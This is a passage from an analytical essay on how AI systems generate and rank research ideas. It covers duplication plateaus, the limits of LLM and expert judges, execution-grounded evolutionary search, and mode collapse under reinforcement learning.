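Asking for one idea per fresh session gave the lowest score in the table. The plain-prompt ideas came from 20 lists of 100, so about 95% of the pairs in the sample were of ideas from different lists. Avoiding repeats within a list therefore can't explain much of the difference in scores. More likely, a long list takes the model past its most common first ideas, while a fresh session produces only a first idea. The list of earlier titles used in 2024 therefore probably helped, and 4,000 fully independent requests would probably have produced fewer than 200 distinct ideas. However, this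 evidence comes from lists of 100, and the 2024 title lists may have grown much longer.

### Searching the literature

Hu and colleagues' *Nova* (2024) was an early response to the 2024 result. Over several rounds, the model plans what to look up next, searches for it and uses the findings in its ideas. They reported 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as without the planned search. The gains stopped after three rounds, which suggests that planned search raises the plateau but does not remove it. Nova also clusters its ideas before selecting which to keep, which helps its uniqueness score by removing similar ideas.

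Access to more literature does not widen the range of ideas by itself. In Tang and Yang's study, the four frameworks that could search for papers had breadths between 0.541 and 0.570, compared with 0.546 for the one that couldn't. Agent Laboratory, which simulates a conversation between a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, produced ideas that were the furthest from its starting papers but also the most similar to one another, giving it the lowest breadth. When Chen and colleagues gave two models summaries of full papers instead of abstracts, the mix of ideas moved slightly further from the human mix. If Deng and colleagues are right about starting points, searching should help to the extent that it directs different requests to different papers.

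### Whether more sampling keeps helping

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether generating more ideas could make up for low diversity. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o and measured the cosine distance between them. They repeated this while expanding the pool in steps from 100 to 1,000 ideas. The average distance fell steadily from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

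This is compatible with a plateau because the distance to the nearest idea can shrink even when every new idea is a near-duplicate of an old one, as long as some land slightly closer to a student's idea. The 2024 rule would have counted none of those near-duplicates as new. The matches were also loose. At 1,000 ideas, the average similarity between a student's idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.52, far below 0.8. If each tenfold increase in the pool kept reducing the distance by the same 0.068, which is a crude assumption, reaching an average similarity of 0.8 would take more than ten million ideas.

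Repetition also depends on sample size. In the fitness experiment, 86% of GPT-4o's ideas were unique in pools of 100 and 48% in the full pool of 990, so repetition increases with pool size for product ideas too. Capture-recapture estimates for GPT-4 suggested thousands of possible student products, so a run that stops at 1,000 may end before the curve visibly flattens.

The choice of model probably explains little, since GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Claude had almost the same diversity score on this brief. The narrower topic and fixed template of the research ideas are likelier reasons. Terwiesch and colleagues generated 2,000 product ideas with the same version of Claude. Applying the 0.8 rule to those ideas would show how much of the 2024 plateau is due to the model and how much to the task.

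## What repetition costs a search for the best idea

Repetition harms the over-generate-and-rank method only if the few ideas the method selects are worse than those a more varied pool would have given. How much worse they are depends on how well the ranking step picks out good ideas.

### The best of 200 and the best of 4,000

Suppose that the quality $Q$ of distinct ideas follows a normal distribution, that the ideas are independent of one another, and that the ranker always picks the best one. In standard deviations above the average idea, the expected quality of its pick from $n$ ideas is

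$$E[\max(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)] \approx \begin{cases} 2.75 & n = 200 \\ 3.62 & n = 4{,}000 \end{cases}$$

Having 200 distinct ideas instead of 4,000, as in the 2024 study, would then make the best idea 0.87 standard deviations worse. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 20 distinct ideas to 200 improves the best idea about as much as going from 200 to 4,000.

Real rankers make mistakes. If a ranker's scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, an idea that scores $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The expected quality of the top-scoring idea is therefore $\rho$ times what it would be with a perfect ranker.

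| Correlation between ranking and quality | Pick from 200 | Pick from 4,000 | Cost of repetition |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 2.75 | 3.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the overall scores of the top-ranked AI ideas had a standard deviation of 1.34 points on the ten-point scale. Given that spread, repetition would lower the selected idea's score by about 1.2 points with a perfect ranker and 0.2 points with a weak one. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the spread came from disagreement between reviewers.

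When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the ideas' quality, judging limits the search more than the number of distinct ideas does. Raising the correlation to about 0.26 would help as much as increasing the number of distinct ideas from 200 to 4,000, and raising it to 0.5 would help almost five times as much.

The result assumes that idea quality follows a normal distribution, which understates the value of a large pool if a few ideas are far better than the rest. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, repetition would lower the quality of a perfect ranker's top choice by about three standard deviations. The calculation also treats the 200 ideas as a fair sample of what a varied pool would contain, although the ideas a model generates most often could be better or worse than its rare ones. It also assumes that the ranker is as reliable for outstanding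 ideas as for ordinary ones.

### How well anyone can rank untested ideas

To test language models as judges, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* took the quarter of ideas with the highest average expert scores and the quarter with the lowest. It measured how often each judge put an idea in the correct group, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pipeline's ranker did best, at 53.3%. The other four scored between 43.3% and 51.7%.

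The experts did little better at predicting one another. When the researchers split the reviewers at random into two halves, agreement between the halves was 56.1%. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions, whose reviewers could see experimental results.

Under the normal model, a ranker with a correlation of 0.2 would score about 60% on this test, while 53.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. This estimate is rough because the test may have used only 60 ideas, a size that fits all five judges' percentages. The standard error would then be about six points, too large to distinguish 53.3% from guessing, 56.1% or 60%. The judges were also 2024 models. Newer ones may do better, but experts' scores are a poor measure of improvement if the experts barely agree with each other.

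The ranker's success in picking accepted ICLR papers did not carry over to untried ideas. The ideas Si chose by hand received an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the ranker's choices. A better judge could therefore have found better ideas in the pool, at least in the reviewers' view.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A reviewer's opinion of a proposal is only a prediction. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such predictions by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts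 then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished with higher scores, but the differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

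Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and small or absent gains. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, which may have weakened the papers. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

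For choosing among ideas, the correlation between the two sets of scores matters more than the averages. Among the AI ideas, it was −0.09 for the overall score and 0.17 for effectiveness. With only 24 ideas, the margins of error are wide enough that a true correlation of 0.2 would fit both figures. Even so, a language model that imitated expert reviewers perfectly might be a weak judge of which ideas would succeed.

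This suggests that poor judgement hurt the 2024 pipeline more than repetition did. In the normal model, with 200 distinct ideas, replacing a perfect ranker with one whose correlation with idea quality is 0.2 lowers the expected quality of the chosen idea by 2.2 standard deviations. Repetition then lowers it by another 0.17.

### Using experiments to rank ideas

Running every idea would avoid guessing. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system to do this for two machine-learning problems. A language model edits existing code to implement each idea, and the system runs the edited code on GPUs and returns the score.

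The first problem was to improve GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, so that a small model became better at mathematics within a fixed training time. The second was to train a small language model faster in nanoGPT, an open-source codebase. For the second problem, the goal during the search was to minimise the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, in a fixed 25-minute training run. The researchers then timed how long the best recipe took to reach a target loss.

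They used an evolutionary search, which draws on earlier results to write new ideas. After a first batch of fresh ideas, about half of each batch combined or varied ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, the model received a random selection of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. Later batches gradually shifted towards variations. Each batch contained 50 ideas for the mathematics problem and 80 for nanoGPT.

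The researchers compared this search with best-of-N, a form of over-generate and rank that draws $N$ ideas without feedback, tests them by experiment, and keeps the one with the best result. The search clearly beat best-of-N when both had a budget of 160 ideas, and again when both had 240. They made this comparison only for GPT-5 on nanoGPT, over the first three batches, so it does not show how large the advantage would be for other models or longer runs.

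The search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class working on the same problem. Some of that gain may be luck, because the search used the same validation set to choose the winning idea and to score it. On nanoGPT, the search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The best human entry on the public leaderboard took less than 2.1 minutes, so the search missed much better recipes.

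### Two different plateaus

The three models' best results changed differently over ten rounds of search. The table also gives the share of ideas for the mathematics problem that changed only existing settings, such as the learning rate, and not the algorithm.

| Model | Best mathematics accuracy | Lowest nanoGPT loss | Ideas that only changed settings | Progress over the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
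| Baseline | 48.0% | 3.255 | | |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 3.170 | 5.0% | Levelled off early |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 3.208 | 41.1% | Levelled off early |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 3.141 | 3.7% | Kept improving |

This levelling off is a performance plateau, meaning that the best score stops rising. It and the duplication plateau can each happen without the other. A model could keep producing new ideas that all fail, or keep improving a single idea through small changes.

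On the mathematics problem, Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's reweighting and clipping steps, worked better. It used that finding in every later round and, by tuning the settings, reached 69.4% only two rounds after the initial batch. Opus 4.5 improved more steadily but finished almost eight points lower. A flat curve can therefore mean that a search found something good early.

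Many of Sonnet 4.5's variations would probably count as near-duplicates under the 2024 rule. Discarding near-duplicates is reasonable when nobody can tell which variation is better, but it can lose better ideas when experiments can show which is better. Suppose there are 200 families of ideas with 20 variations each, and a quarter of the variance in quality is within families. The best of all 4,000 ideas would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 for the best of 200 ideas, one from each family. Most of the apparent loss from repetition would disappear if the system tested the variations.

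### Rewarding the average idea

Si and colleagues also used the experimental results to train a model, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning. In each round the model wrote a large batch of ideas, and training made it more likely to write the kinds that scored well in the next round. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero.

The average score improved, rising from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem. But the best score in each batch, which matters most to someone looking for a discovery, fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either problem.

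Meanwhile, the ideas became much more repetitive. On nanoGPT, two simple proposals accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. One replaced a method of rescaling values inside the network with a similar method, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model. Training, rather than the prompt, caused this mode collapse.

This happens because training rewards a high average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.7 the 30% of the time it runs and 0 otherwise. The ambitious idea averages 0.21, so training favours the safe one, yet a batch of 128 ambitious attempts would almost certainly include a 0.7. The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter during training, and ideas that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run. Si and colleagues tried adding a penalty for similar ideas but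 stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds, so that remedy remains largely untested.

Training does not always narrow a model's ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-8B covered more kinds of research than the original, raising the coverage score from 0.738 to 0.943. Deliberately swapping in unfamiliar actions early in the process contributed to the increase. The score measures spread across seven broad categories, so it could rise even if the model repeated itself within each one.

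A higher average is also useful in itself when a system acts on each idea as it comes. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model suggests ideas to another that writes the code. Training the first model on execution results improved performance by 11.5% in relative terms.

### Variety when there are only a few attempts

Repetition can also hurt a system that tries only a handful of ideas. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They analysed 11,000 runs, using the types of machine-learning model that an agent planned in its first few drafts, at most five, to measure diversity. If $p_k$ is the share of plans that use type $k$, the measure is the entropy

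$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is 0 when every plan uses the same type and rises as the plans spread across more types.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals. However, the results formed two clusters, one of stronger and one of weaker language models, so variety might only accompany general ability. To test whether variety itself helped, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions. They removed the prompts that encouraged variety and asked the agents for similar ideas instead. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent design and 8.4 for another.

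About half of that decline came from two competitions in text normalisation, which converts written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on. Variety helped here largely by giving agents alternatives to ideas they couldn't implement, and that benefit may shrink as agents get better at coding.

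The experiment tested the harm from making ideas more alike, not whether extra variety would help an ordinary agent. Changing the sampling temperature had no effect on the medal rate. *FML-bench* (2025) also found that variety had a limited role. Among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. But variety did not decide the results when different models ran the same agent design, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability.

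### When a correct answer can be recognised

When a cheap test can confirm a correct answer, as in programming, repeated sampling needs no judge of quality. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 200 attempts have an 18% chance of solving it at least once, and 4,000 have a 98% chance. Attempts that look very similar may still differ in whether they succeed, since correcting a single step can make a failed program or proof work. Repeated mistakes waste computation, but they don't prevent a test from identifying a correct answer. Sampling stops helping when every attempt depends on an approach that cannot work, as when the MLE-bench agents kept returning to T5.

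Checkable problems can also lead to very original work. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to do it. The proof is certified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a mathematical way of encoding information.

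The 2024 plateau came from an older model writing short proposals that the pipeline could not test. One proof is little evidence of how varied the newer model's other attempts were, but it does show that repetition among short sampled ideas does not generally limit what AI can discover.
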